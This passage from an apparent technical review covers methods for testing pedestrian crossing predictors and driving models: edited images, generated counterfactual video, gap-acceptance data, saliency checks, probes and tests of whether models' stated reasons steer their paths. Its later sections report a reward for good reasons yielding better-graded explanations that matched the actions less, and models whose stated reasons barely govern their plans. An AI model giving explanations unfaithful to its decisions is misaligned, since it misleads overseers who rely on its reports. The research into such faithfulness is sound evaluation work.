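Deleting an entry from a list of objects tests prediction and planning, but it bypasses the cameras. To test a system that works from pixels, engineers have to edit the images. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes: inserting a pedestrian on an open road, removing the car ahead, turning day into night, and adding rain.

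They did not measure whether a planner braked. They measured how far each edit moved the image's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from it:

shift = ‖z(edited) − z(original)‖ / ‖z(original)‖

Here z is the representation and the bars denote vector length. The researchers divided the average shift for the pedestrian and car edits by the average shift for night and rain. For DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, the ratio was 0.43, so changes in light and weather shifted the representation more than twice as much as changes in road users. For the compact representation that the researchers trained for driving, the ratio was 1.41, so changes in road users had the larger effect.

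A ratio below 1 is unsurprising in a general-purpose network, since night changes almost every pixel and a pedestrian changes few. The driving representation still shifted by 0.52 for night and rain, compared with 0.69 for DINOv2. Its ratio is higher mainly because it responds more strongly to road users (0.74 against 0.30). The published averages combine inserted pedestrians with removed cars, so they don't give the response to pedestrians alone. Rain also matters to a planner, because a car needs more distance to stop on a wet road.

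Inserting an object into an image is harder than removing one. *TrafficImag* (2026) tested image editors on vehicles in roadside views and found that GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of removals but 76.7% of insertions. To insert a vehicle, an editor must get its position, direction, size, lighting and contact with the ground right, and correctly show which objects it blocks and which block it. A walking pedestrian also needs a believable posture.

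### Generated video and simulated streets

Crossing predictors need video, which generative world models can produce. These networks generate driving scenes from some combination of past frames, planned movements and instructions. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from the British company Wayve with separate controls for the weather, the country, the position of each road user and the presence of pedestrian crossings. In principle, a tester could use it to remove a zebra crossing without moving the people.

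Waymo (2026) describes a similar model that can replay a recorded drive with a different action, for instance to check whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. Testers can also change traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. One demonstration shows a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, an extreme version of the clothing test. Waymo says that older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recorded views, break down when the new route is too far from the original.

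James (2025) reports that Wayve built its next model, GAIA-3, specifically to evaluate driving systems. According to EVMagz, a trade site, GAIA-3's uses include generating dangerous "what-if" scenarios and testing systems under changed visual conditions.

These are the companies' own claims, and independent results for general-purpose video generators are less encouraging. On 20 traffic scenarios in *TrafficImag*, the best generator made the requested change in 55.0% of cases, and the other two did so in 43.3% and 35.0%. Some videos started correctly but, near the end, strayed from the requested route or changed the vehicle's identity.

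A generator trained on recordings may also have learned the correlations that the tester wants to break. If people in its training data usually wait near zebra crossings, asking it to remove a crossing may also remove the waiting person or move them further back. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) notes that text instructions often give too little control for counterfactual reasoning, and that some methods confine the edit to a marked region to avoid such side effects.

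Generated replays can omit the event that made a recording worth testing. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van, and an engineer asks what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. A world model that receives only the frames before the child appeared has no information about the child. It may generate a convincing video of an empty road, and a planner would pass the test without having to respond to the child.

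In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactual prediction in the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different action. For each of 186 cases, they recorded the original drive, a second run in which the car behaved differently and the event still happened, and a third with the same changed behaviour but no event. They then scored how closely each generated video resembled the second run compared with the third. A score of 0 means the event was missing, 1 means a full match with the second run, and 0.5 means the video resembled both runs equally.

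Two published world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers carried over pixels from the rest of the recording and used the models only to fill the gaps, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. All the reported events involved vehicles, because the ten pedestrian cases were too few to report. The test window was only one second long, and the other road users followed fixed scripts. Over a longer period, a pedestrian would react to the car's braking, so replaying their recorded movements would also be wrong.

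Events don't go missing in an ordinary simulator, because the tester controls every object. *CausalCity* (McDuff, Song and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator in which researchers can make wet roads change how drivers behave and then check whether an algorithm detects the link. It simulated only vehicles, although Microsoft's *CausalCity* page announced plans to add people. Simulators also have a realism gap, because their streets and pedestrians are artificial. Generated video can look more like a real street, but the tester has less control over what is in it.

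### Is it the model or the edit?

If a tester edits a pedestrian's coat from red to blue and the predicted chance of crossing shifts by six percentage points, the model may be responding to the colour or to a flaw from the editing software, such as blurred legs or a faint outline around the pedestrian.

A sham edit helps to separate these explanations. The tester uses the same software to redraw the coat in its original red and runs the model again. If this moves the prediction by five points on average over many scenes, colour accounts for only about one of the six points. Some of the studies above have similar controls. Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of causal and non-causal road users, which separates the effect of which road users were deleted from that of how many. Zhang and colleagues recorded a run without the event, so they could tell a missing vehicle from a badly drawn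 one.

Editing faults can also make a bad model look good. If a tester inserts a pedestrian and the car brakes, the planner may have responded to a smudge that the editing left on the road. To test for this, the tester can use the same software to insert a harmless object of the same size, such as a bin on the pavement, and check that the car doesn't brake.

Changing a scene gradually helps distinguish the effect of the intended change from that of an editing artefact. If engineers move the approaching car closer in five steps and the prediction falls at each one, the shrinking gap is a more likely cause than an artefact, which would usually produce a jump at the first edit or an irregular pattern. Undoing the change should restore the original prediction.

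People should check the edited scenes before anyone sees the model's output, so that the result doesn't influence which scenes they reject. They need to confirm that each edit made the intended change and no others. For a crossing predictor, they should also check the bounding box and pose estimate, because an edit that disturbs either one changes an input the tester meant to hold fixed.

If a failure appears with one scene-editing tool but disappears with another or in a simulator, the first tool is the more likely cause. If it appears with every tool and in the simulator, the model is probably the cause, and engineers can then try to reproduce the failure on a test track with a physical dummy.

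## Comparison with measured pedestrian behaviour

Since at least 1953, traffic researchers have measured when pedestrians choose to cross, and engineers can use these measurements to judge whether a model responds strongly enough to a change in the scene.

### Time, distance and speed

Crossing decisions correlate strongly with the approaching car's time to arrival, which is its distance divided by its speed. Someone who crosses in front of the car accepts the gap, and someone who lets it pass rejects the gap. Researchers call this choice gap acceptance and often describe it with a logistic curve. Here is one with invented coefficients, where T is the time to arrival in seconds and D is the distance in metres:

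log-odds of crossing = −6 + 1.0 × T + 0.03 × D

| Time to arrival | Chance of crossing, car at 30 km/h | Chance of crossing, car at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 10% | 15% |
| 4 s | 27% | 42% |
| 5 s | 56% | 75% |
| 6 s | 82% | 92% |

Half of the pedestrians accept a gap of 4.8 seconds in front of the slower car and 4.2 seconds in front of the faster one. When both cars would take the same time to arrive, the faster one is farther away, and the pedestrians in this example judge the gap partly by distance.

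Such a curve shows how much the prediction should change, whereas the earlier test of the woman at the kerb checked only the direction of the change. When the car at 40 km/h moves from 50 m to 20 m away, the log-odds fall by 3.6, so a prediction of 30% should drop to about 1%. A model that lowered it only to 27% would pass the earlier test but fail this one.

Some evidence from real streets suggests that people accept shorter time gaps from faster cars. Terwilliger, Glazer and colleagues (2019) studied 195 crossings filmed from cars in Greater Boston in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*. People stepped into the car's path with less time to spare when it was travelling at 20–30 mph than at 10–20 mph (p = 0.011 in the results table). The other two comparisons between speed bands were not significant. In a separate online experiment, 66 people tended to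 overestimate how long a car at 30 mph would take to arrive, and Terwilliger and colleagues think this error explains the Boston result.

An earlier laboratory study by Petzoldt found the same overestimation, but no evidence that it affected which gaps people accepted. Terwilliger and colleagues suggest that Petzoldt's participants may have learned to correct for the error in a predictable setting. *The role of eye movements in perceiving vehicle speed and time-to-arrival* cites other work in which speed and distance influenced both the estimates and the decisions.

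The behaviour of the Boston drivers may also explain part of the difference. A car at 15 mph may be slow because its driver has started to yield, and braking increases the time to arrival. In 34% of 284 recorded approaches, the driver slowed enough to increase the time to arrival before the pedestrian stepped in front of the car. Terwilliger and colleagues infer that people tend to cross only when drivers do this, but in about two thirds of the approaches the driver had not. The recordings also include no one who decided to wait, so they can't be used to calculate the share of gaps that people accept.

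If the effect is real, engineers can use it to test a learned predictor. With the time to arrival fixed at four seconds, the predicted chance of crossing should rise with the car's speed. If the predictor relies on the shortcut that a slowing car means the pedestrian will cross, the predicted chance would probably fall as speed rises.

### Waiting, walking and signs of yielding

*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction Using Machine Learning Methods* (Zhang, 2024) lists the other main factors as zebra crossings, waiting time, walking speed and missed gaps. Missed gaps and waiting time seem to have opposite effects in the data from *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024). German participants who had let five gaps pass accepted an average gap of 5.5 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had let two pass. But those who had waited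 25 seconds accepted slightly longer gaps than those who had waited five seconds (6.2 against 5.9 seconds).

This is probably because cautious people wait longer, so those still at the kerb after 25 seconds tend to be more cautious than those who left early. The comparison therefore doesn't show how waiting changes any one person's decision. A model that learned the association could still misjudge an impatient person who had waited only because a long queue of cars was passing.

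People who walk faster can use shorter gaps. Zhang and colleagues cite a formula in which the shortest acceptable gap is the width of the road divided by walking speed, plus a safety margin. In their German results, the average accepted gap did fall as walking speed rose, from 6.2 seconds at 0.75 m/s to 5.2 seconds at 2 m/s. But on a road 6 m wide, the formula predicts a fall of five seconds, not one. People may speed up once they are in the road, or their walking speed may affect their choice of gap less than the formula implies.

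*Cross or Wait?* (Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) compared places with and without a zebra crossing. It used 1,279 encounters from two linked simulators in Leeds, which put a real driver and a real pedestrian on the same virtual street. A logistic regression correctly predicted whether the pedestrian would cross in 91.4% of encounters at zebras and 80.5% elsewhere. A small neural network raised accuracy away from zebras to 88.9% but barely changed it at zebras.

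The study concludes that pedestrian behaviour is more predictable at zebra crossings. However, if 91% of people at zebras crossed, always predicting "cross" would give almost the same accuracy and F1 as the models achieved there. Since people crossed 836 times in total, this would mean that about 40% of people crossed at places without a zebra. The models may have learned that people are much more likely to cross at a zebra, but very little about who waits there.

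A pedestrian can also judge whether a car can stop. *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* treats crossing as safe when the car can stop before the zebra crossing with only gentle braking. The required deceleration is the car's speed squared divided by twice its distance from the zebra crossing. At 40 km/h, that is a gentle 1.2 m/s² from 50 m away and 3.1 m/s² from 20 m.

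### A model built from a mechanism

A logistic curve gives the chance that someone will cross, but not the moment they set off. Evidence-accumulation models, which Markkula and other traffic researchers adapted from cognitive psychology, cover both. For a pedestrian at the kerb, a simple version works like this:

1. The running total of evidence for crossing starts at zero when the approaching car comes into view.
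2. At each moment, the model turns the car's time to arrival, and often its distance, into a piece of evidence. A long time to arrival counts for crossing and a short one against.
3. It adds that evidence to the total, along with some random noise.
4. When the total reaches a fixed boundary, the pedestrian decides to cross, and starts walking after a short delay for movement.

In symbols, the change in the total D over a short time dt is

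dD = v dt + σ dW

where v is the current strength of the evidence, called the drift, and σ dW is the noise.

In an invented example without noise, the drift equals the time to arrival in seconds minus four, and the pedestrian crosses when the total reaches a boundary of 1. If the car starts six seconds away, the total reaches the boundary after 0.6 seconds. If it starts 5.5 seconds away, that takes one second. If it starts five seconds away, the total peaks at 0.5 and then falls as the car gets closer, so the pedestrian waits. If the driver then brakes and the time to arrival grows again, the total can still reach 1, and the pedestrian crosses late. With noise, some pedestrians cross and others wait when the same car is five seconds away.

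This explains why crossing times in front of a yielding car can form two peaks, one before the car has slowed much and one after it has clearly yielded. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications on such models in traffic, six of them mainly about pedestrians crossing. In a broader model of drivers and pedestrians by Markkula and colleagues (2023), only the versions that included both accumulation and uncertain perception reproduced the two peaks.

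The evidence for accumulation comes mostly from studies of drivers. Seven of the reviewed publications compare accumulation with a fixed threshold, where a person acts as soon as a single quantity, such as time to arrival, crosses a set value. Five favour accumulation, one finds a partial improvement, and all six concern braking, car following or steering. The only comparison that studied pedestrians, by Tian and colleagues (2025), favours the threshold model. However, it reused an older accumulation model without refitting it, which may have put the accumulation model at a disadvantage. Most of this literature also comes from a small community, since 23 of the 28 publications share an author with the review.

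### Do learned models reproduce human behaviour?

In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) analysed the output of trajectory predictors the way behavioural researchers would analyse people. RMSE (root mean square error) is the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and true positions. They studied vehicles on two American highways, US101 and I80, but the method would also suit pedestrians.

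Three models, trained on the same recordings, each received three seconds of a vehicle's movement and predicted the next five. CSP-LSTM is a neural network that accounts for neighbouring vehicles. IPBT combines candidate paths from a map and checks them for collisions. BIP-KM infers each vehicle's goal from the map and the laws of motion, and ignores all other vehicles. Five seconds ahead, the error was 4.5 m for CSP-LSTM, 5.6 m for IPBT and 6.2 m for BIP-KM.

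The researchers then checked whether the models reproduced patterns seen in human drivers. When a car on a slip road and a car on the highway approach the same merging point, the one due to arrive earlier usually goes first. All three models reproduced this almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match). BIP-KM did so without any information about the other car, so a model evidently doesn't need to account for interaction to reproduce the pattern. It will usually appear if both cars just continue as they are.

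A courtesy lane change is a better test, because the highway driver moves over to let someone in. On US101, real drivers changed lanes significantly more often when the two cars were due at the merging point within a second of each other. None of the models showed this difference. CSP-LSTM, which had the lowest error, also predicted the fewest lane changes around merges on both highways. The models' predicted paths also generally came within 0.3 m of other vehicles more often than real drivers did, although the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and so could not make room.

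The courtesy result is weaker than it looks. The human pattern was significant in only one of ten comparisons (five time windows on each of two highways). Its p-value was 0.037, and one value that low could easily arise by chance among ten comparisons. Srinivasan and colleagues also examined only each model's most likely path, so a model that gave every courteous lane change a 30% chance would seem never to predict one. The finding that the most accurate model predicted the fewest lane changes doesn't depend on the significance test, though it may partly reflect the use of only the most likely path.

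A low average error can hide a model's failure to predict a rare behaviour. In an invented example, five of 1,000 people near a kerb step out and walk across at 1.4 m/s, while the rest stand still. A model that predicts everybody will stand still is wrong by an average of 2.1 m over three seconds for those five and has no error for the others, so its average error is 1 cm. A second model predicts all five crossings but misplaces everyone by 20 cm. The first model has a much lower average error and a slightly lower RMSE (17 cm against 20 cm), even though it misses every person who walks into the road.

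To find differences between predicted and real crossing behaviour, engineers can run a pedestrian predictor on scenes in which the car is two to seven seconds away and plot how often it predicts a crossing against the car's time to arrival. They can then compare the steepness and midpoint of that curve with those of real pedestrians. They can repeat the test with faster cars, with and without a zebra crossing, and with a car that yields.

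### Crossing in Germany and Japan

The virtual-reality data that Zhang and colleagues used are the best available evidence on whether such regularities carry over between countries. In Saarbrücken and Tokyo, 60 people each crossed the same virtual two-lane street 60 times, physically walking while wearing a headset. This setup removes the differences in cameras, streets and labels that confuse comparisons between JAAD and PIE.

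Participants in Japan were more cautious than those in Germany. On streets without a zebra crossing, they waited a median of 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 in Germany, and accepted larger gaps on average. The median accepted gap for people crossing alone was 6.5 seconds in both countries, but German choices varied more, with the middle half spanning 3.0 seconds, compared with 2.0 in Japan. When virtual companions crossed in a risky four-second gap, the German median fell to 5.5 seconds and the Japanese median stayed at 6.5, although some Japanese participants followed the companions.

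The researchers trained models on data from one country and tested them on data from the other. For these results, nobody appears in both the training and the test data.

| Prediction and model | Tested on Germany: trained there / on Japan | Tested on Japan: trained there / on Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, neural network (average error) | 1.13 s / 1.10 s | 1.03 s / 1.07 s |
| Use of the zebra, neural network (accuracy) | 93.7% / 91.3% | 94.5% / 91.7% |
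| Path, random forest, before stepping out (average error) | 0.73 m / 0.79 m | 0.85 m / 1.01 m |
| Path, random forest, at the moment of stepping out (average error) | 0.43 m / 0.44 m | 0.47 m / 0.47 m |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, transferred best for predicting paths once it also had the cars' positions and speeds, and the distance to the zebra crossing, at the moment the person entered the road. The neural network transferred best for predicting gaps and zebra crossing use.

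The gap predictions were almost as accurate in the other country as in the one where the models were trained, and the network trained in Japan did slightly better on the German data than the one trained in Germany. But this may be weak evidence of how well it captured either group, because the models mostly predicted something close to a typical gap, and the typical gap was the same in both countries. On the German data, the middle half of the network's predictions spanned 1.5 seconds, half the true spread.

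To build one model for both countries, Zhang and colleagues used clustering to group similar crossings regardless of country, then gave the model each crossing's group as an extra input. Its average error for accepted gaps was 1.055 seconds, slightly lower than the 1.082 for separate national models and 1.064 for a single model trained on the combined data without the groups.

Clustering helped much more with paths. Before the person stepped out, the random forest's average error was 0.79 m with separate models, 0.73 m with combined training and 0.65 m with three clusters. Grouping people by whether they used the zebra did slightly better, at 0.63 m. For predicting zebra use itself, combined training was best (95.2% accuracy, against 94.8% with clusters). Knowing whether a person would use the zebra was therefore more useful for predicting their path than knowing which country they were in.

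All the cars drove at 30 km/h unless they were stopping at a zebra crossing. Time and distance therefore rose and fell together, so a model trained on these data cannot learn which one pedestrians use. It could transfer well from Saarbrücken to Tokyo and still fail on a 50 km/h road in either city.

### When the car has no driver

Pedestrians may also behave differently because the car is driverless, a concept shift that the car itself causes. They may accept shorter gaps if they believe the car will always stop, or wait for a clearer sign if they look for a driver's face and find none.

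If pedestrians treated a driverless car as if it were one second further away, the chance that a pedestrian crosses four seconds in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h would rise from 27% to 56% on the illustrative curve. A predictor trained on human-driven cars would still give 27%.

Measuring this effect is hard because driverless cars may also drive differently. If they yield more often, people will cross in front of them more often even if they don't care who is driving. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* describes an experiment meant to separate the effect of vehicle type from the effect of driving style. It records whether and when people cross in front of automated and human-driven vehicles, and its general comparison uses only decisions people made before a yielding car had signalled that it would stop. This isolates the effect of vehicle type, but participants can't be injured in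 a collision, so they may take risks they would avoid on a street.

Researchers would need to compare approaches in the field at the same speed, distance and braking, and record whether the pedestrian could tell that nobody was driving. They would also need to repeat the measurements, because people will learn how the cars behave. The Boston recordings can't provide this comparison because people were driving all the cars.

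Some developers may add a light or display to tell pedestrians that the car is yielding. In an accumulation model by Pekkanen and colleagues (2022), which Bontje and colleagues review, such a signal worked like a fixed addition to the evidence for crossing. A pedestrian predictor trained on ordinary cars would have no examples of this signal in its training data.

### What mechanistic models gain and lose

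An accumulation model can represent each of these changes, with a higher boundary for more cautious pedestrians and extra evidence for a yielding signal. Engineers can estimate a few parameters from local observations instead of retraining a whole network. Pekkanen and colleagues re-estimated two parameters when they applied their model to an independent dataset. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* reports that a similar model of drivers turning left also predicted behaviour in conditions absent from its fitting data.

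Only ten of the 28 publications in the review tested an accumulation model on withheld data, a withheld condition or an independent dataset. Most of those that estimated parameters used one set for all participants, which describes an average pedestrian and may not match any individual.

Direct comparisons with learned models have given mixed results. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann et al., 2023) tested a model that combines accumulation with perception and reasoning about the other road user. According to the review, the model predicted paths better than data-driven models but did no better at predicting the decision to go or wait. In Tian and colleagues' study, an accumulation model reproduced pedestrians' crossing decisions about as well as a neural network.

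A mechanistic model covers only the factors its designers put in. Most of these models take the movement of one approaching vehicle as input. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) lists two-way roads, mobile phones and groups among the factors that complicate crossing decisions. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) extends a mechanistic model to a stream of cars. But a neural network that processes camera images can also respond to a turned head, a pushchair or a child running after a ball, if it has learned to.

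Engineers can check a learned model against a mechanistic one while still using the learned model for prediction. If the two disagree about a lone adult watching a single car, the learned model needs investigation, but a disagreement about a crowd leaving a football ground may only mean that the mechanistic model lacks the relevant inputs.

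## Inspection of a model's internals and stated reasons

When a learned crossing predictor's output doesn't match measured pedestrian behaviour, engineers can look inside the network for the cause. Some newer driving models also output a written reason for each manoeuvre, which seems easier to inspect than the network itself.

### Which pixels affect the output

An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each pixel a score for its effect on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Grad-CAM does a similar calculation at a late layer of the network, where each value covers a patch of the image, so its maps are coarser. In a street photograph, high scores might appear on a pedestrian's legs or on the stripes of a zebra crossing.

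In the two-town example, where each cue counts as +1 or −1, the gradients of the log-odds are the cues' weights, 1.39 for the step and 2.94 for the zebra, so the map correctly ranks the zebra first. The gradient of the predicted probability can be misleading, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes and can badly underestimate the effect of large ones. For a person who steps towards the road near a zebra, the predicted probability is 98.7%, where the probability curve is almost flat. Based on the gradient at that point, removing the zebra would lower the probability by less than 8 percentage points, but the true drop is 81 points.

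A heat map also shows only which part of the image the network used. A bright patch on a pedestrian's head may mean that the network uses the direction of the head, or that it responds to a white hat.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

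In a second check, researchers trained networks on images with random labels. Many explanation methods still produced a sensible outline of a handwritten zero, even though the network could only guess at digits. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks.

Maps that fail in this way mostly trace edges. On a street image, such a map would outline the pedestrian even if the network had relied entirely on the zebra crossing, so an assessor could easily wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the pedestrian.

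Later work has repaired some methods and shown that the randomisation check is harder to interpret. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered two methods so that the outline disappears when the weights are random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that coarse maps, including Grad-CAM's, look more alike before and after randomisation simply because of their low resolution. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports that Yona and Greenfeld found in 2021 that the result also depends on the data. Researchers still use the check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image transformer, and the maps changed strongly.

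The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A map of random noise generated from the network's weights would pass, because any change to the weights would change the noise.

### Reading a property and changing it

A concept probe tests whether someone could read a property, such as head orientation, from a network's activations, the internal values that it computes for an image. The tester records the activations h for many labelled pedestrians and fits a simple classifier to them:

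chance that the person is looking at the car = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are the fitted weights, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the classifier works on new pedestrians, the activations contain information about head orientation. An intervention then tests whether the network uses that information. The tester changes the activations to indicate a different head orientation, runs the rest of the network and measures the change in the predicted chance of crossing.

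The two tests can disagree. Suppose an invented network has two activations, one for head orientation (+1 for facing the car, −1 for facing away) and one for a zebra crossing, and its last layer computes

log-odds of crossing = 0 × head + 2.94 × zebra

A probe detects head orientation perfectly, but switching the head activation from −1 to +1 doesn't change the model's output, because the last layer gives that activation no weight. This could easily happen in a real network that developers first trained on general photographs, since that training would leave it with many features that the crossing task never uses.

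Interventions can mislead as well. Suppose the head activation is noisy, and people near zebra crossings look at cars more often. The probe will then also give weight to the zebra activation, perhaps 0.5 compared with 1 for the head. If the tester adds these weights to the activations, the zebra activation rises by 0.5 and the log-odds by 1.47. The network appears to use head orientation, although it has responded only to the zebra activation. To prevent this, the tester can fit the probe on pedestrians who look at the car equally often with and without a zebra crossing, and check that the intervention does not change the zebra activation.

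A probe also needs labels for the property it is trained to detect. In *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026) labelled whether pedestrians were looking at the car in 695 scenes, with boxes around faces and bodies. They labelled only pedestrians taller than 70 pixels, so a probe trained on these labels couldn't show what a network encodes about people further away.

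The same study used an intervention to find which road user had made a driver stop or swerve. The researchers trained a network to predict whether the driver would continue or react, then masked the network's internal features for one road user at a time. They picked the road user whose removal most increased the network's confidence that the driver would continue. This method matched human judgements of the main hazard better than earlier methods, with a reported gain of 20.6%. It identifies which pedestrian affected the prediction, but not whether the network responded to that person's gaze, movement or position.

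### Driving answers without a picture

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, DriveBench, to test whether these models' answers about driving depend on the images. They gave 12 models normal street images, images degraded in one of 15 ways (such as fog, darkness or a failed camera) and completely black images.

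One task was to choose a road user's direction of movement from three options, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with the images and 59.5% with black images in their place. The larger version of LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% in both cases. People scored 93.3% with the images. The questions named the camera and the object's position in its image, which is often enough for a good guess. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed.

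Other models did depend on the images. When given black images, the largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, and Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%. These scores are below chance, perhaps because the models sometimes sensibly declined to choose an answer. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions per task and a margin of error of about seven points.

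Open-ended answers made it harder to detect when a model was not using the images. Another language model graded GPT-4o's planning advice at 75.8 out of 100 when GPT-4o was given the images and 73.2 when it was not. Advice such as keeping a safe distance is plausible on almost any street, so a grader can reward it whether or not the model used the image.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't measure current ones. The black-image test is still useful because it is easy to run and needs no access to a model's internals. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists newer benchmarks, including one that uses real fog, snow and darkness instead of artificial image damage.

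### Training a model to state causes

Vision-language-action models produce both text and a driving plan. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one that writes a short causal explanation, such as that it is slowing for a pedestrian on a crossing, and then plans the next six seconds of driving.

To create training examples, labellers watched the two seconds before a driver's decision and listed what could have influenced it. For a driver who yielded to a pedestrian, this part of the video ended half a second before the braking began, so that labellers could not list a later event as a cause. They then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence connecting it to the causes they had listed. GPT-5 or a similar model did most of this work for the 700,000 clips.

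This procedure keeps future events out of the explanations, but nobody asked the drivers why they acted, and the labellers already knew each decision when they wrote the reason for it. If a driver slowed for a speed bump while a pedestrian stood nearby, a label that gave the pedestrian as the reason would look as convincing as the correct one.

Training on the explanations improved driving. On difficult scenes, the model's minADE over six predicted paths was 0.87 m, compared with 0.99 m for a version trained only on paths. In 75 simulated scenes, the car left the drivable area in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but this difference was well within the margin of error. The simulated pedestrians only replayed recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

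*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model made its decision. NVIDIA's results support functional reasoning. Reasoning could be functional without being faithful if learning to write explanations improved the network's internal representation of a street but the text itself had no effect on the vehicle's path.

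NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning on a small version of the model, with rewards for different qualities:

| Training | Grade for reasons (0 to 5) | Agreement between reason and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
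| Rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for giving good reasons, its explanations got better grades but matched the car's path less well. An assessor who read only the explanations would have seen an improvement.

The agreement reward fixed this, but it compares only the manoeuvre in the text with the manoeuvre in the path. A model that chose a path first and then wrote a matching explanation would earn the full reward.

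### Did the stated reason govern the action?

The design of these models allows them to plan a path without relying on the text. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part of Alpamayo that plans the path also receives the images and the car's recent motion. It could therefore use the car's speed as a shortcut, whatever reason the model has written. In some other designs, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the text and the path come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text.

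Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much a model's stated reason affects its planned path. They kept the images fixed, edited the stated reason and measured how far the path moved, then subtracted the movement caused by paraphrasing the reason. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They tested Alpamayo-R1 (without reinforcement learning), its successor Alpamayo-1.5 (with reinforcement learning), AutoVLA and ORION.

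| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten | 64 cm | 48 cm | 26 cm | −2 cm |
| Decision negated | 60 cm | 10 cm | 4 cm | 11 cm |
| Decision taken from another scene | 48 cm | 7 cm | 11 cm | 2 cm |
| Reason deleted | 0.5 cm | 22 cm | 67 cm | 18 cm |
| Cameras blanked | 328 cm | 324 cm | 258 cm | 241 cm |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.)

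AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to whether any text was present, and much less to its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning, but deleting its stated reason changed its path no more than paraphrasing it did. A false reason can therefore pull the path off course, but the model's own reason seems to add little to what the images and the car's motion already provide.

The 64 cm is 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, which Manalu and colleagues regard as weak. Blanking the cameras is an extreme change, though, so it is better to compare the result with the response expected from the edits. A car at 10 m/s travels 60 m in six seconds. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after about 17 m, so changing "stop" to "continue" should move the end of the path by about 43 m. The rewritten decisions moved it by 2.1 m on average. Some edits only reversed a small sideways movement, which should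 have much less effect, but the average still looks low.

Other evidence on Alpamayo-1.5 is mixed. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a simulator study called VLADriveBench found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, while ORION's does not. This fits the order in the table. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and found that its path did not change, but they tested only one scene.

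Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models questions about causes, such as whether a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing was affecting the car yet. The models' scores on these questions barely correlated with the accuracy of their paths (−0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

Checking whether the text and path agree is a poor substitute for these edits. AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the meaning of the text barely moved the path. The model also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which can determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text and path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. But Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, and a car that moves left around a parked truck often returns to the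 middle of its lane. Some of the mismatches may be measurement errors.

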